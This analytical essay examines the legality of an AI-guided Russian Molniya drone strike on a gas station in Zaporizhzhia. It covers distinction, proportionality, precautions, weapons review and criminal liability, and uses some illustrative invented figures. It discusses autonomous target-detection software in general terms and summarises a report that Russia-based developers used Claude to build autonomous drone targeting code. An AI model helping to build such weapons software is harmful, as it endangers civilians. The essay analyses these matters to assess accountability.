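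Other reports suggest that Russian forces were choosing gas stations as a category. On 17 July, Ukraine's military intelligence said that Rubicon had orders to hit civilian gas stations, trucks, buses and cars near the front (Chiu, 2026, *Ukrainian Intel Warns of Russian Campaign to Target Frontline Civilian Logistics*). This is one side's account of the other's orders, and it may not apply to whichever unit launched the Molniya. Meduza reports that the Telegram channel Rybar described the campaign as an attempt to cause a fuel crisis in the large cities near the front. That description is harder to dismiss because Rybar is close to the Russian Defence Ministry. An attack meant to leave a city's residents without fuel is not an attack on a military objective, even if the shortage also affects some soldiers.

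### Would destroying a tank have helped Russia militarily?

If soldiers did refuel at the station, it probably contributed to military action, and having mostly civilian customers would not by itself protect it. Russia would still have needed a definite advantage from the attack.

The likely target class makes this harder to show. Army vehicles and generators mostly run on diesel or petrol, although some soldiers' cars may run on gas. If the soldiers bought only diesel, the propane tank contributed nothing to their supply. A Russian officer could fairly answer that blowing up the tank would close the whole station, diesel pumps included, but the interruption might be short. The consultant Serhii Kuiun told the Kyiv Independent that because the main fuel tanks are underground, reopening a damaged station usually means replacing the pumps, for $20,000 to $30,000. Soldiers could also drive to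 another station in the city.

Russia's better argument is that the military advantage came from the campaign as a whole. Several states interpret "military advantage" as the advantage from an entire attack rather than from each part of it, and Kevliuk says the strikes significantly complicate operations near the front but are not a critical blow to the army. By October they had destroyed more than 300 stations in six months (The Moscow Times, *Российские удары разрушили более 300 украинских АЗС за полгода*, 2026). Ukraine's central bank found in July that the attacks had not substantially affected the fuel sector overall (Карп’як, *CIR*, Radio Svoboda). That finding does not rule out a local military advantage, because troops near one city can run short of fuel even when the sector does well nationally.

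Even if Russia may add up the advantages from 300 strikes in a campaign, each station must also meet the other condition, that it contributes to military action, before Russia may attack it. Otherwise an attacker could lawfully attack any number of civilian stations by including them in a campaign against a few military ones.

The flight was reportedly a test of the drone, which raises another problem. If so, much of what the Russians gained came from watching how it performed. Article 52 requires the advantage to come from destroying the object, so test results do not count. But a unit might well test a new drone on a target it wanted to destroy anyway.

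No reported UN finding addresses whether the gas station attacks were lawful. UN human rights monitors counted 23 civilians killed and 229 injured in Zaporizhzhia region in June, according to OHCHR's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). UN News' *Ukraine* (2026) covers the July casualties, but neither source assesses the stations' status. In October the UN's commission of inquiry found that Russian commanders had committed war crimes by attacking Ukraine's energy infrastructure. According to the summary in United Nations in Ukraine's *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (2026), the commission relied partly on the commanders' knowledge that civilians could not do without the heating plants in winter. It could not simply apply that reasoning to a gas station in July, and would have to look at who was using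 the station.

### Retaliation

Beskrestnov thinks that Russia is destroying stations near the front in retaliation for Ukrainian strikes on Russian logistics. The Russian state outlet Sputnik also describes attacks on fuel depots, supply stations and railway hubs as "in retaliation" in *Russia Keeps Hammering Ukraine’s Energy Grid* (2026).

Retaliation would not make a civilian station a lawful target. In the laws of war, a reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act by which one side tries to make the other stop violating those laws. Article 52 bans reprisals against civilian objects, so Russia could not justify the strike by pointing to Ukrainian attacks, even unlawful ones. If the station was supplying the army, Russia could attack it, even out of revenge, subject to the other rules.

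### War-sustaining objects

The United States, which is not a party to the protocol, takes a wider view of military objectives. Its military manuals define them to include objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, which can cover an industry whose earnings pay for the war. American lawyers cite the Union's destruction of Confederate cotton in the Civil War, because the Confederacy sold cotton to buy arms. From 2015 the United States also bombed oil facilities and tanker trucks that financed the Islamic State.

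Supporters of this view argue that cutting off an enemy's main income may end a war sooner than fighting its army would. The argument is most persuasive when a force depends heavily on one source of money. Critics, including the ICRC, usually object that earning money is too remote from "military action". A government must collect the money, decide to spend it on the war and buy something with it before any soldier benefits. Almost every business that pays tax sustains a war in this sense, so it is hard to see what would remain civilian.

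The wider view would not help Russia much. A single city gas station earns no export revenue and probably funds a negligible share of Ukraine's military budget. Russia has also defended the campaign as an attack on military logistics, an argument that relies on the ordinary definition rather than the wider one.

Ukraine's strikes on refineries raise the issue more directly. bne IntelliNews' *Russia hits over 200 Ukrainian petrol stations in June-July campaign* calls the Russian campaign their mirror image. The comparison is apt politically, but a refinery usually has a closer link to military action than a city gas station because it can supply an army with fuel in bulk. *Russia's fuel crisis* (Thal, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian campaign is disrupting Russian military logistics as well as fuel supplies. That supports the case for some of these strikes, though striking a refinery that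 supplied only civilians would need another justification.

Some of Ukraine's stated reasons are closer to the American view. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in July that Ukrainian forces had hit oil infrastructure at a port in the St Petersburg area "which earns money for the Russian war", according to Fortune (2026). Earning money for the war is not enough to make the port a lawful target under Article 52, although it might qualify for another reason, such as shipping fuel to Russian forces.

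The same test applies to the gas stations Ukraine has attacked in Russia's Belgorod region. Ivan Stupak, the former security service officer, told the Kyiv Independent that Russian troops there fill cars, buggies and quad bikes at commercial stations, and also fill canisters for the generators that charge their attack drones. He also named the supply routes and the parts of the front they serve. This is more detailed than anything Russia has published about the station in Zaporizhzhia, but it describes an area rather than individual stations, and Ukraine would need similar information about each station it hit. The UN commission could not fully investigate Ukrainian attacks on energy infrastructure in Russia because Russia did not allow access.

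### Choosing a site and choosing a target class

People can violate the principle of distinction before a drone like the Molniya chooses a target, either by sending it to a civilian site or by training it to look for a class of civilian objects.

Some older weapons look for a class of object that is usually a lawful target. Brimstone, for example, looks for armoured vehicles, which are nearly always military by nature. If it recognises one correctly, it has probably found a lawful target, whoever chose the area. A propane tank, however, looks the same whether it supplies taxis or an army unit, so the drone's detector can establish that an object is a propane tank but not that it is a military objective.

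The people who chose the station therefore had to apply the principle of distinction entirely themselves. They needed information about who used it, and the software could not make up for a lack of that information.

The V2U attacks that the mayor of Kharkiv described raise the same problem. RBC-Ukraine reports that almost all the strikes hit "gas stations located at fueling stations", which presumably means the liquefied-gas installations at petrol stations. If so, this is further evidence that by May people had trained drones to find gas tanks as a class of target, although gas tanks are normally civilian objects.

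Beskrestnov's example of a drone that attacks the first warehouse it sees is even worse, because nobody can have checked what that warehouse is used for. The Molniya's operators at least chose one station and could have checked it.

### The four combinations

The table classifies a strike by whether the site was lawful and whether the drone hit the right object. A site is lawful if the people who chose it had good grounds at the time to regard it as a military objective. "Right" means only that the object belongs to the target class, the kind of object the operators intended to hit.

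| Site | Object | Where the breach of distinction lies |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | Right: a propane tank | In the choice of site |
| Unlawful | Wrong: a parked van | In the choice of site |
| Lawful | Right: a propane tank | Nowhere, if the tank is part of the military objective |
| Lawful | Wrong: a parked van | In the decision to rely on the software, if the operators had no good reason to trust it |

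If the gas station was not a lawful target, a perfect detector would only have made the drone better at destroying civilian property, and a detection mistake would not excuse the operators. Even if the van belonged to soldiers, the operators would have hit it by luck while attacking a civilian station.

The operators had no right to make this attack, and the drone's precision does not make it lawful. Precision may reduce the damage, because a drone that reliably hits the tank is less likely to hit the house next door.

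The drone of 6 July hit a wall, so it does not fit neatly into any of the four rows. This makes little difference if the site was an unlawful target. Article 52 forbids making a civilian object the object of attack, even if the attack fails to reach it, so the operators would have committed the same breach of distinction whether the drone hit a tank, hit the wall or failed to explode.

### If the station had been lawful

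At a lawful site, more depends on what the machine chooses. Article 51 of the protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those that use a weapon that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective" (Crimes of War, *Art 51*). A single wrong choice does not show that a drone is such a weapon, because every weapon sometimes misses. But the operators need good reason to expect that it will usually hit what they may lawfully attack, and a crew still learning how its drone fails would have had trouble showing that.

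The legal importance of the machine's choice of object also varies with the site. In the invented example of the station with 2 tanks and 40 other objects, an average of 0.8 of the 2.6 detections, or 31%, were wrong. Let's say 25 of the other objects are pumps and other parts of the station, and 15 are visitors' cars. If the whole station is a military objective, mistaking a pump for a tank does not violate distinction. Only the false detections of cars matter, and they average 15 × 0.02 = 0.3, or about 12% of all detections. A stricter lawyer would count only the equipment that supplies the army as a lawful target, which would raise the figure.

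Local officials say these drones have also targeted recruitment centres. The case for treating a recruitment centre as a military objective is much stronger than for a gas station, because it belongs to the armed forces and provides them with soldiers. But it may look like the other buildings on its street. If the operators gave the drone only an approximate location and a picture of the type of building, the software would determine whether the drone attacked the recruitment centre or a school beside it. In that case, a better detector could prevent a violation.

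People would still have to decide whether the software was good enough to trust with that choice. A lawful site also would not have made up for a badly chosen target class. If Ukrainian soldiers had used the station only for diesel, and destroying the gas tank would not have interrupted their supply, a drone trained to find gas tanks would have attacked the wrong thing even if its detector had worked perfectly.

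The three deaths apparently resulted from a flight error, so the choice of target would be no more relevant to them if the station had been lawful to attack. If the station had been supplying the army, the case against the operators would concern the route past the apartment building and the people they could expect to find near it.

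## Could the drone take account of the people nearby?

As far as anyone has reported, the drone could not take account of the people nearby. Officials have described code for recognising targets such as propane tanks, according to Meduza, but no account mentions a category for people or a rule for holding back when people are present. The Russians who planned the flight could have taken account of bystanders before launch, as the laws of war required, but nobody could do so afterwards.

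### Tanks and people

An object detector scores a tank in much the same way whether the forecourt is empty or a family is standing beside the tank. To take account of the family, the software would need a category for people and a rule for how their presence changes the attack, such as "break off if a person is within 30 metres of the target". Without that rule, a drone could correctly label every person at the station and still dive at the target.

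The free version of YOLOv5, which Beskrestnov said these drones usually run, comes trained to recognise 80 categories of everyday object, including "person". Developers who retrain it to find tanks usually replace those categories with their own. If the Molniya's software could not recognise people, it was probably because its developers had no use for that category.

Telling civilians from combatants is much harder. A civilian loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part in the fighting. A combatant gains protection by surrendering or by being too badly wounded or sick to fight. Either change can happen within seconds and may depend on a gesture or on what the person was doing a minute earlier. The ICRC (2026) warned in August that autonomous weapons aimed at people would endanger wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians.

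Clothing is an unreliable guide to who is a combatant. When Russia hit a restaurant in Kramatorsk in 2023, off-duty soldiers were eating there with friends and relatives, and some of the soldiers wore a mix of uniform and civilian clothes. They were still combatants, whereas wearing an old army jacket doesn't make a civilian one. Gas stations near the front probably have a similar mix of customers.

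The Molniya did not need to tell civilians from combatants to find a tank, but it would have needed to do so to judge whether an attack was proportionate, because only harm to civilians and civilian objects counts against the attacker. Software that can detect people but cannot tell who they are could still follow a cruder rule and break off the attack whenever it detects anyone nearby.

### Indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks

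Article 51 of Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker:

- does not direct it at a specific military objective;
- uses a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one; or
- uses a weapon or method whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires.

If the station was an ordinary civilian one, the attack had no military objective. If it was a lawful target, the second point matters most. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), whether an autonomous weapon can be directed depends on how well its target profile fits the definition of a military objective, how accurate its sensor is, how reliable its software is, and how accurately it strikes. The Molniya's target profile fits that definition poorly, since most propane tanks are civilian, and on 6 July the drone did not strike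 accurately.

The ICRC says that using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing". It is especially worried about weapons that keep learning after activation, which the Molniya probably didn't do.

Article 51 also treats an attack as indiscriminate if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage anticipated. This rule, known as proportionality, depends on what the attacker could expect at the time, so the actual toll of three deaths does not determine whether the strike broke it.

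By the acting mayor's count, the 54 strikes on the city's gas stations killed four people and injured 29, or about one death for every 14 strikes and one injury for every two. This gives a rough idea of the harm to expect from a strike, though the operators did not have these figures on 6 July and the figures cover several kinds of drone. If a station was fuelling an army unit, some lawyers would accept that much expected harm, especially if closing the station would hold up a military operation. Proportionality is therefore a weaker argument against the operators than distinction.

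The expected harm also has to include harm to people along the route. Far more people live in the apartment blocks under the flight path than stand at the pumps, so even a small chance of a crash could add a lot to the total. To estimate how much, a commander would need to know how often the drones hit buildings.

### Who could take precautions, and when?

Article 57 of the protocol requires attackers to take precautions. The table shows who could have taken each one.

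| Duty | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | Planners, by finding out who used the station | Nobody; the software could at most confirm that an object was a tank |
| Choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low | Planners and crew, through the explosive charge, route and hour | Nobody |
| Refrain if the expected civilian harm is excessive | Whoever approved the flight | Nobody |
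| Cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful | Crew, until take-off | Only software with a rule for it, and no account reports one |
| Warn civilians, unless circumstances do not permit | Russian commanders | Nobody |

The software could not take on the duty to verify. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that developers train the software on what a category of target looks like but never show it the actual object. He thinks such an attack could still violate that duty, even though no person made the final selection.

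The planners had several ways to reduce the danger, including their choice of charge. According to www1.ru (2025), a Russian serviceman described shaped, fragmentation and thermobaric charges for the Molniya-2. A shaped charge concentrates much of its force in one direction, which suits a steel tank, while a fragmentation charge spreads metal over a wide area and is mainly useful against people. It is not known which charge this drone carried. Kramer's description of a "hail of shrapnel" does not identify it, because any explosion against a wall throws out fragments.

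The planners also chose to fly in daylight, although the tank would still have been there in the middle of the night, when fewer people buy fuel. They may have done so because the software needed a clear picture. If so, the drone's dependence on its camera exposed more people to danger.

A warning would have been less of a military disadvantage to Russia here than in an attack on troops, who can leave, though it would have given Ukrainian air defences time to prepare. The drone's silence made it harder for Ukrainians to warn one another. Three days before the strike, Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, reported that the new Molniyas might evade conventional drone detectors. The laws of war allow attackers to use weapons that are hard to detect, but if people have less time to take cover, the attacker should expect to hurt more of them.

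The duty to cancel an attack raises a harder problem, because it applies when it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. With no link to the drone, neither could become apparent to the crew after launch. Read literally, the rule would let attackers avoid the duty by choosing a weapon that sends back no information.

The usual answer is that the earlier duties then become more demanding. The ICRC argues that an attack by an autonomous weapon starts when a person activates it, much as some rules on mines apply from when someone lays one. Lawyers disagree about this, but if the attack started only when the software picked a tank, no person could comply with the rules at that point. In the ICRC's view, commanders must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, and allow for any changes they can reasonably foresee. For the Molniya,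 they would have to consider every object the detector might identify as a tank and the people likely to be near each one.

Planners must also consider whether a different weapon would endanger fewer civilians. Russia had Molniyas that a pilot could steer using live video. Article 57 requires only feasible precautions, and a Russian commander could argue that using a piloted drone was not feasible because radio links fail at low altitude and Ukrainians hunt drone pilots. That argument is reasonable for some flights but less convincing for this one, since Russia was also attacking the city's gas stations with piloted drones.

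### How old was the operators' information?

Even careful planners would have been working with old information. Assume that the drone flew 14 kilometres, roughly the distance from the front to the city, in a straight line at 100 kilometres an hour. The flight would have taken:

14 ÷ 100 × 60 = 8.4 minutes

If the assumed distance and speed are right, anything the operators knew about the people at the station would have been at least 8.4 minutes old when the drone arrived. A winding route would have added to the delay.

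The assumed speed lies between two published figures. Russia's Defence Ministry, quoted by www1.ru, gives 120 kilometres an hour for the Molniya-2, at which the flight would take 7.0 minutes. *Atlant Aero Molniya*, an entry in a database of military equipment, gives a maximum of 90 kilometres an hour for the basic model, at which it would take 9.3 minutes. Neither figure is for the version with the AI computer, which may fly at a different speed.

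Suppose, again with invented figures, that three people are at the station on average, that they arrive at random and independently of one another, and that each stays for five minutes. The number present then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting random arrivals. The chance that nobody is there is e⁻³, or about 5%.

A picture of an empty forecourt at take-off would not improve those odds, because anyone there when the drone arrived would have come after the picture was taken. This holds at both 90 and 120 kilometres an hour, since either flight lasts longer than five minutes.

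A live picture would make a large difference. At this rate, one person arrives every 100 seconds on average. If a pilot saw an empty forecourt ten seconds before impact, there would be about a 90% chance (e⁻⁰·¹) that nobody would arrive in those ten seconds.

Customers do not arrive independently, because people share cars. If they always came in pairs and the average were still three people, the chance of finding nobody would rise to about 22% (e⁻¹·⁵). Air-raid warnings change where people are, and the drone exploded close to people who were sheltering. An average from a quiet day might therefore have overestimated the number of people at the pumps and underestimated the number beside the wall.

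### Missiles that nobody could call back

*Out of Control*, a July 2026 study by Ottinetti, Morhoieva and colleagues, deals with the same gap between launch and impact. It examines four attacks in which Russia fired cruise missiles at places where soldiers were gathering briefly, or where Russian sources said they were. Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian group that documents war crimes, and the legal organisation Project Expedite Justice produced the study jointly.

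| Strike | What Russia was reportedly aiming at | Estimated flight time | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinnytsia, 14 July 2022 | Meeting of air force commanders and arms suppliers | 40–50 minutes | 29 killed, at least 154 injured |
| Kramatorsk, 27 June 2023 | "Temporary command post" in a restaurant | 9–15 minutes | 13 killed, 60 injured |
| Zlatopil, 4 July 2023 | Soldiers expected at a cafe after a funeral | About 10 minutes or more | 42 injured |
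| Chernihiv, 19 August 2023 | Gathering of military drone specialists in a theatre | About 19 minutes | 7 killed, 193 injured |

The Kramatorsk case rests on interviews with 22 witnesses and survivors, satellite images and an analysis of the damage. The other cases rely mainly on public material, plus three witness accounts from Zlatopil. The researchers estimated flight times from distances and missile speeds, and from air-raid alerts and radar data where they had them. They looked for flights of about ten minutes or more, which they call a practical indicator and not a legal threshold. Because they chose the cases for their similarities, the study cannot show how common such attacks are.

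A Russian informant last observed the restaurant in Kramatorsk at about 5 p.m., and the missile hit at 7:29 p.m. By then, the diners might have been entirely different people. The missile carried a warhead of about 500 kilograms, and nobody could redirect or recall it. Only two of the 13 people it killed were serving soldiers.

Ottinetti and colleagues conclude that the Kramatorsk strike was a war crime because it was indiscriminate and its planners knew it could cause excessive civilian harm. They take this conclusion from an earlier Truth Hounds investigation, which did not determine whether Russia could lawfully target the soldiers there. They do not call the other three strikes war crimes, because the evidence is insufficient, but they recommend further investigation of all four.

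Their main argument is that the legality of using a weapon that cannot be recalled depends heavily on what the attackers checked before launch. Even a precise missile requires these checks, because it can hit the right coordinates after the soldiers have left. In Zlatopil, the funeral's organisers asked the mourners to disperse about ten minutes before the missile hit. The crowd shrank from hundreds to a few dozen at most, and the missile landed 800 metres away.

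The study's conclusion about Kramatorsk does not apply to the gas station. The Molniya carries about a hundredth of the explosive, and its flight may have been slightly shorter than the ten minutes the researchers looked for. In the missile cases, the delay made it uncertain whether the target would still be there, but a propane tank does not move, so at the gas station the delay mainly made it uncertain who would be nearby.

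The argument about checking before launch still applies to the Molniya. Its operators chose a weapon they could not call back, so not knowing who was nearby does not excuse them. Before launch, they had to take account of the people they could expect to be there.

### Would a weapon that sees be safer?

The best argument for the drone is that it could cause fewer and smaller explosions than shells, which cannot see a target. To destroy a gas tank from 14 kilometres away, a gun crew without guided ammunition would probably need many shells, most of which would land elsewhere in the neighbourhood. A drone that recognises the tank might destroy it with one small charge. Drones of this kind could therefore spare civilians even if nobody ever taught them to recognise people.

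Developers could go further and build a drone that breaks off its attack when people appear. A gun crew can't stop a shell after firing it. Breaking off would cost the attacker little, since *Atlant Aero Molniya* puts the drone's average price at about $1,000, before the AI module. An army that took precautions seriously would have good reason to want this function, and Russia already seems to have had most of the parts for it.

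Making the function work would be harder. With the invented camera and speed from the earlier example, a person 1.7 metres tall would appear about 5 pixels high at 200 metres, eight seconds before impact. At 50 metres, with two seconds left, the same person would be about 19 pixels high. The camera also cannot see people in the station's shop or behind a wall. A drone that broke off its attack would need to be able to disarm its charge or reach open ground before it came down.

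Commanders might not want to leave the function on. If a station is empty only 5% of the time during the day, a drone that reliably detected people would break off 95% of its daytime attacks. Ukrainians could also protect a tank by putting shop-window dummies beside it. A commander who wanted to destroy the station would be tempted to attack at night, which would be better for civilians, or to switch the function off.

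The drone crashed on the way, so the function could have made a difference on 6 July only if it had also covered people along the route.

A fair test of whether weapons that can see spare civilians would compare the civilian harm per attack from these weapons and from blind ones, against similar targets, at similar times of day and in similar neighbourhoods. It would also have to include attacks that a pilot or program broke off, because those are the cases in which seeing helped.

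The Ukrainian figures on piloted drones do not allow this comparison, because they leave out the occasions when a pilot saw a civilian and turned away, and they provide little information about software that would have to follow a rule. Krikunenko reports that the T4P initiative, which documents crimes in the war, had recorded 4,137 attacks by drones with a live camera by 11 August 2026, and that 1,717 of them killed, injured or otherwise harmed people. Ukraine's prosecutor general counts 967 people killed in attacks on civilians by short-range drones since the invasion began.

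The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* disagrees with the defenders of these weapons, stating that military AI often increases risks and causes significant harm instead of making battlefields safer for civilians. That judgement also covers other military uses of AI, such as intelligence analysis and cyber operations. The Zaporizhzhia figures could provide more direct evidence if officials separated the 54 strikes by type of guidance. Even then, there would be few strikes to compare, and Russia may have used different drones against different stations.

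The argument that weapons able to see their surroundings are safer is plausible for a mature drone that breaks off its attack when it detects people. It is much weaker for the drone used on 6 July, which had no known function of that kind and was apparently still being tested.

### Testing the drone over a city

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to review whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Because the duty already applies during development, Russia could not put off the review by calling the flights tests. It also could not easily rely on an earlier review of the ordinary Molniya, because software that chooses the target changes how the weapon works. States do not have to publish their reviews, and none of the accounts of the drone mentions one.

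A reviewer would need to know how often the software picks the wrong object and how often the drone hits something on the way. Measuring these rates requires testing the drone, but Russia could have done much of that testing over ruined towns.

Such tests would not fully show how the drone would perform in war. The ICRC notes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, because the enemy may hack or deceive them. But the Russians could have learned how the drone performed under those conditions by attacking military positions at the front, far from any inhabited town.

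The flights over Zaporizhzhia also differed from the usual military use of autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out. In almost all cases, a person supervises the weapon and can intervene. The Molniya flew into an inhabited city with nobody supervising it.

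The protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and it has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, but it has none for how reliable a weapon is. The Molniya's operators could therefore say that they expected it to get past the apartment building, though that would be hard to believe if they were flying it to find its errors. A proper review should have recorded any earlier crashes, and those records would show how much of the danger Russian commanders already knew about.

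## Who can be held responsible for the deaths?

The best candidate for criminal responsibility is whoever chose the gas station, and a prosecutor could argue the case without mentioning the drone's software. Sending a weapon to attack a civilian object is a war crime even if the weapon misses. It would be much harder to convict anyone of killing Bubynets, Svirin and Karpiy, because nobody seems to have meant to kill them. Russia is responsible for what its armed forces do whether or not anyone intended the result, but the families have no easy way of getting compensation from it.

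### The attack and the killing

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists the war crimes for which the court can try people. Three of them might apply to this strike.

| War crime | What the accused must have meant or known | Does anyone have to die? | Fit with 6 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing an attack against a civilian object | Meant to attack the object and knew the facts that made it civilian | No | Good, if this was an ordinary gas station |
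| Directing an attack against civilians | Meant civilians to be the target | No | Poor; nothing suggests the operators were aiming at people |
| Launching an attack that will cause clearly excessive civilian harm | Knew the harm would be clearly excessive | No | Poor; most strikes on the city's stations killed nobody |

For the first crime, the prosecutor would have to prove that the accused directed an attack, that its object was civilian, and that the accused meant to attack that object. Someone who flies an explosive drone to a gas station to blow up its tank has directed an attack and probably meant to attack that object. A trial would mostly be about whether the object was civilian and what the accused knew.

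The burden of proof would help the defence. Judges must acquit a defendant if they doubt his guilt, even though the laws of war require attackers to treat an object as civilian when its status is in doubt. An officer who honestly believed that army trucks refuelled at the station could rely on the statute's rule on mistakes of fact, even if his belief was careless. The evidence about who used the station may therefore be enough to show that Russia broke the laws of war but not enough to convict the officer.

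At the ICC, the three deaths would matter mainly at sentencing, when judges consider the harm to victims and their families. Under some national laws, such as England's, a person who commits a dangerous crime and unintentionally kills someone in the process can be guilty of manslaughter. The Rome Statute has no such rule, so an ICC prosecutor who wanted a conviction for the killings themselves would have to prove that the accused had the required state of mind about the deaths.

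### Did anyone intend the deaths?

Article 30 of the statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision says otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2014 the court's appeals judges, ruling in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, interpreted the second test as requiring virtual certainty. Someone who launches a drone thinking only that people may die does not meet that standard.

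Judging by the figures from Zaporizhzhia, a single launch was far from virtually certain to kill anyone. Probably only two of the 54 strikes in the acting mayor's count, about 4%, did so. A crew that knew these figures would have expected their drone to kill nobody.

For someone who ordered the whole series, the figures look different. If each strike had a 1 in 27 chance of killing someone, independently of the others, the chance of at least one fatal strike in 54 would be:

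1 − (26 ÷ 27)⁵⁴ ≈ 87%

This figure is rough because the strikes involved different drones and only two were fatal. Still, it suggests that a general could be nearly sure of causing deaths even if none of his crews was. It is doubtful whether a court would accept this as intent. The builder of a long tunnel may also be nearly sure that someone will die, and nobody calls that murder, but the builder is acting lawfully, unlike a general who orders attacks on civilian gas stations.

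Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, should be enough for a conviction. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it was when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, of attacks on civilians. The tribunal was interpreting the word "wilfully" in Additional Protocol I. The Rome Statute uses "intentionally" instead. The ICC accepted a form of risk-taking as intent in an early decision in the Lubanga case, but rejected it in later decisions. Supporters of the broader reading argue that the ICC's crimes come from the protocol and should require the same mental state. Opponents reply that the drafters chose the wording deliberately, and that judges shouldn't widen a crime by interpretation.

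Ukrainian law favours the prosecution more on this point. Its criminal code recognises indirect intent, where a person foresees a harmful result and does not want it, but consciously accepts that it may happen. A planner who routed a drone past an apartment building, knowing it might hit the building, could meet that definition.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks "Who intended those deaths?" and answers that the operators chose a category of target but no victim. He is probably right that nobody intended the deaths, at least in the sense of Article 30. Someone may still have committed a crime, because directing an attack at a civilian object requires no victim. His article also states that criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. The operators seem to have had that intent, since they programmed this drone to fly to this station.

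### The crew and its commanders

Several people may have shared the choice of destination. One officer may have drawn up a list of gas stations and another approved it, before a crew entered the coordinates and launched the drone. Article 25 covers people who commit a crime, order it, or commit it through someone else, even if that person is innocent. A crew member who received only coordinates might not have known what was there. But if the same crew loaded software that looked for propane tanks, they must have had some idea of what was there.

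A soldier can also plead superior orders, but only if he was legally bound to obey the order, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. An order to destroy a gas station 14 kilometres from the front might meet the last condition, particularly if his officers told him that the Ukrainian army refuelled there, whereas an order to shoot prisoners never does. The defence would be much weaker for whoever selected the station, because that person had to have a reason for selecting it.

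Commanders who gave no order can still be responsible under Article 28. The prosecutor must prove that:

- the accused had effective command and control over forces that committed a crime;
- he knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to;
- he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, punish it or refer it for investigation; and
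- the crime resulted from his failure to control them properly.

"Should have known" is a far lower standard than the one Article 30 sets. A Russian commander could hardly say he was unaware of the attacks on gas stations, since the Defence Ministry was publicising some of them. He would more likely say he believed the stations were supplying the army.

Command responsibility is hard to prove. In 2018 the ICC's appeals judges acquitted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic, partly because the trial judges had not properly assessed what he could do about the crimes from another country. A commander in Moscow might make a similar argument about a drone unit near Zaporizhzhia, although Russian generals have a regular chain of command and Bemba led a militia.

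Investigators first need to identify the people who launched the drone on 6 July, and no published account does so. The tentative link between these drones and the 50th "Varyag" brigade is a lead, but it does not show who launched this one.

### The people who trained the software

Training a program to find propane tanks is not a crime in itself, since some tanks belong to armies, so the developers would be liable only if they helped others commit a crime. Article 25 covers people who assist "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime, which is a demanding standard, and people who contribute to a group's crime knowing what the group intends. In either case, a prosecutor would have to show that the developers knew the drones were going to civilian gas stations. A contract for "fuel tank recognition" would not help prove this, so the prosecutor would need other evidence, such as emails asking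 for more footage of city forecourts.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) argues that developers are not responsible if they made a weapon's limitations clear to the people who use it. Responsibility then passes to whoever sends the weapon into battle anyway. This rule is sensible for a finished product, but it works less well if the flights over Zaporizhzhia were tests. In that case, the developers may have asked for the flights, helped to plan them and waited for the results, so they would have taken part in deciding to fly an unproven drone over a city.

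Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes a Russian group writing software of this general kind. Anthropic banned the Russia-based developers, who were using its model Claude to build a swarm of explosive first-person-view drones, a project they called "DronDoc" or "Serafim". They wrote software to steer a drone onto a target by camera, with a small onboard language model to decide whether to attack, observe or return. The system could select targets, including a class called "person", and order a detonation with no human involved. The developers also trained a program on combat footage from Ukraine to classify targets as enemy or friendly, with Russian equipment listed as friendly.

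No evidence connects this project to the drone of 6 July. Anthropic's account of it does not mention the Molniya, an Nvidia module or the Zaporizhzhia strike. The designs also differed, since the swarm's drones shared information with one another and the Molniyas transmitted nothing. The group's demonstration target was in Donetsk region, and Anthropic describes simulations and code loaded onto real circuit boards, but no attack. The work started in mid-May, when Russia was already flying AI-equipped Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia. Readers could easily confuse the two cases, because Castellanos-Jankiewicz's mention of the three dead civilians links to a Guardian briefing with a headline about Anthropic's findings.

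The case still suggests who might write such software. Anthropic thinks the group were freelancers doing both civilian and military work, and eight of their nine accounts were used only for ordinary jobs. The group said it had funding from the Russian Defence Ministry and from the Advanced Research Foundation, a state body that The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) likens to the American defence research agency DARPA. Anthropic could not verify this. If the Molniya's software came from a similar team, the people who trained it may be civilians several contracts removed from the crew, and it would be harder to prove what they knew.

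### Nvidia and the resellers

Nvidia denied selling the Jetson Orin in Russia and told the Times that it cannot track each device after a sale, according to The Insider. It had given a fuller statement earlier in August, when Ukraine found the same module in the S-71M cruise missile. In that statement, printed in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*, the company called the modules "consumer-grade products" for students, developers and startups, said they were not designed for military purposes, and pointed to the trade in "pre-owned" units. It promised "appropriate action" if it found a customer violating US export controls.

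This is believable for a product that costs a few hundred dollars, but it leaves open whether the missile's module had a previous owner or was resold new. Markings on the module dated it to March 2025, three years after the main Western export restrictions and at most 17 months before Ukraine announced the find, so either is possible. Serial numbers might show which, if Nvidia or its distributors kept records of the first sale.

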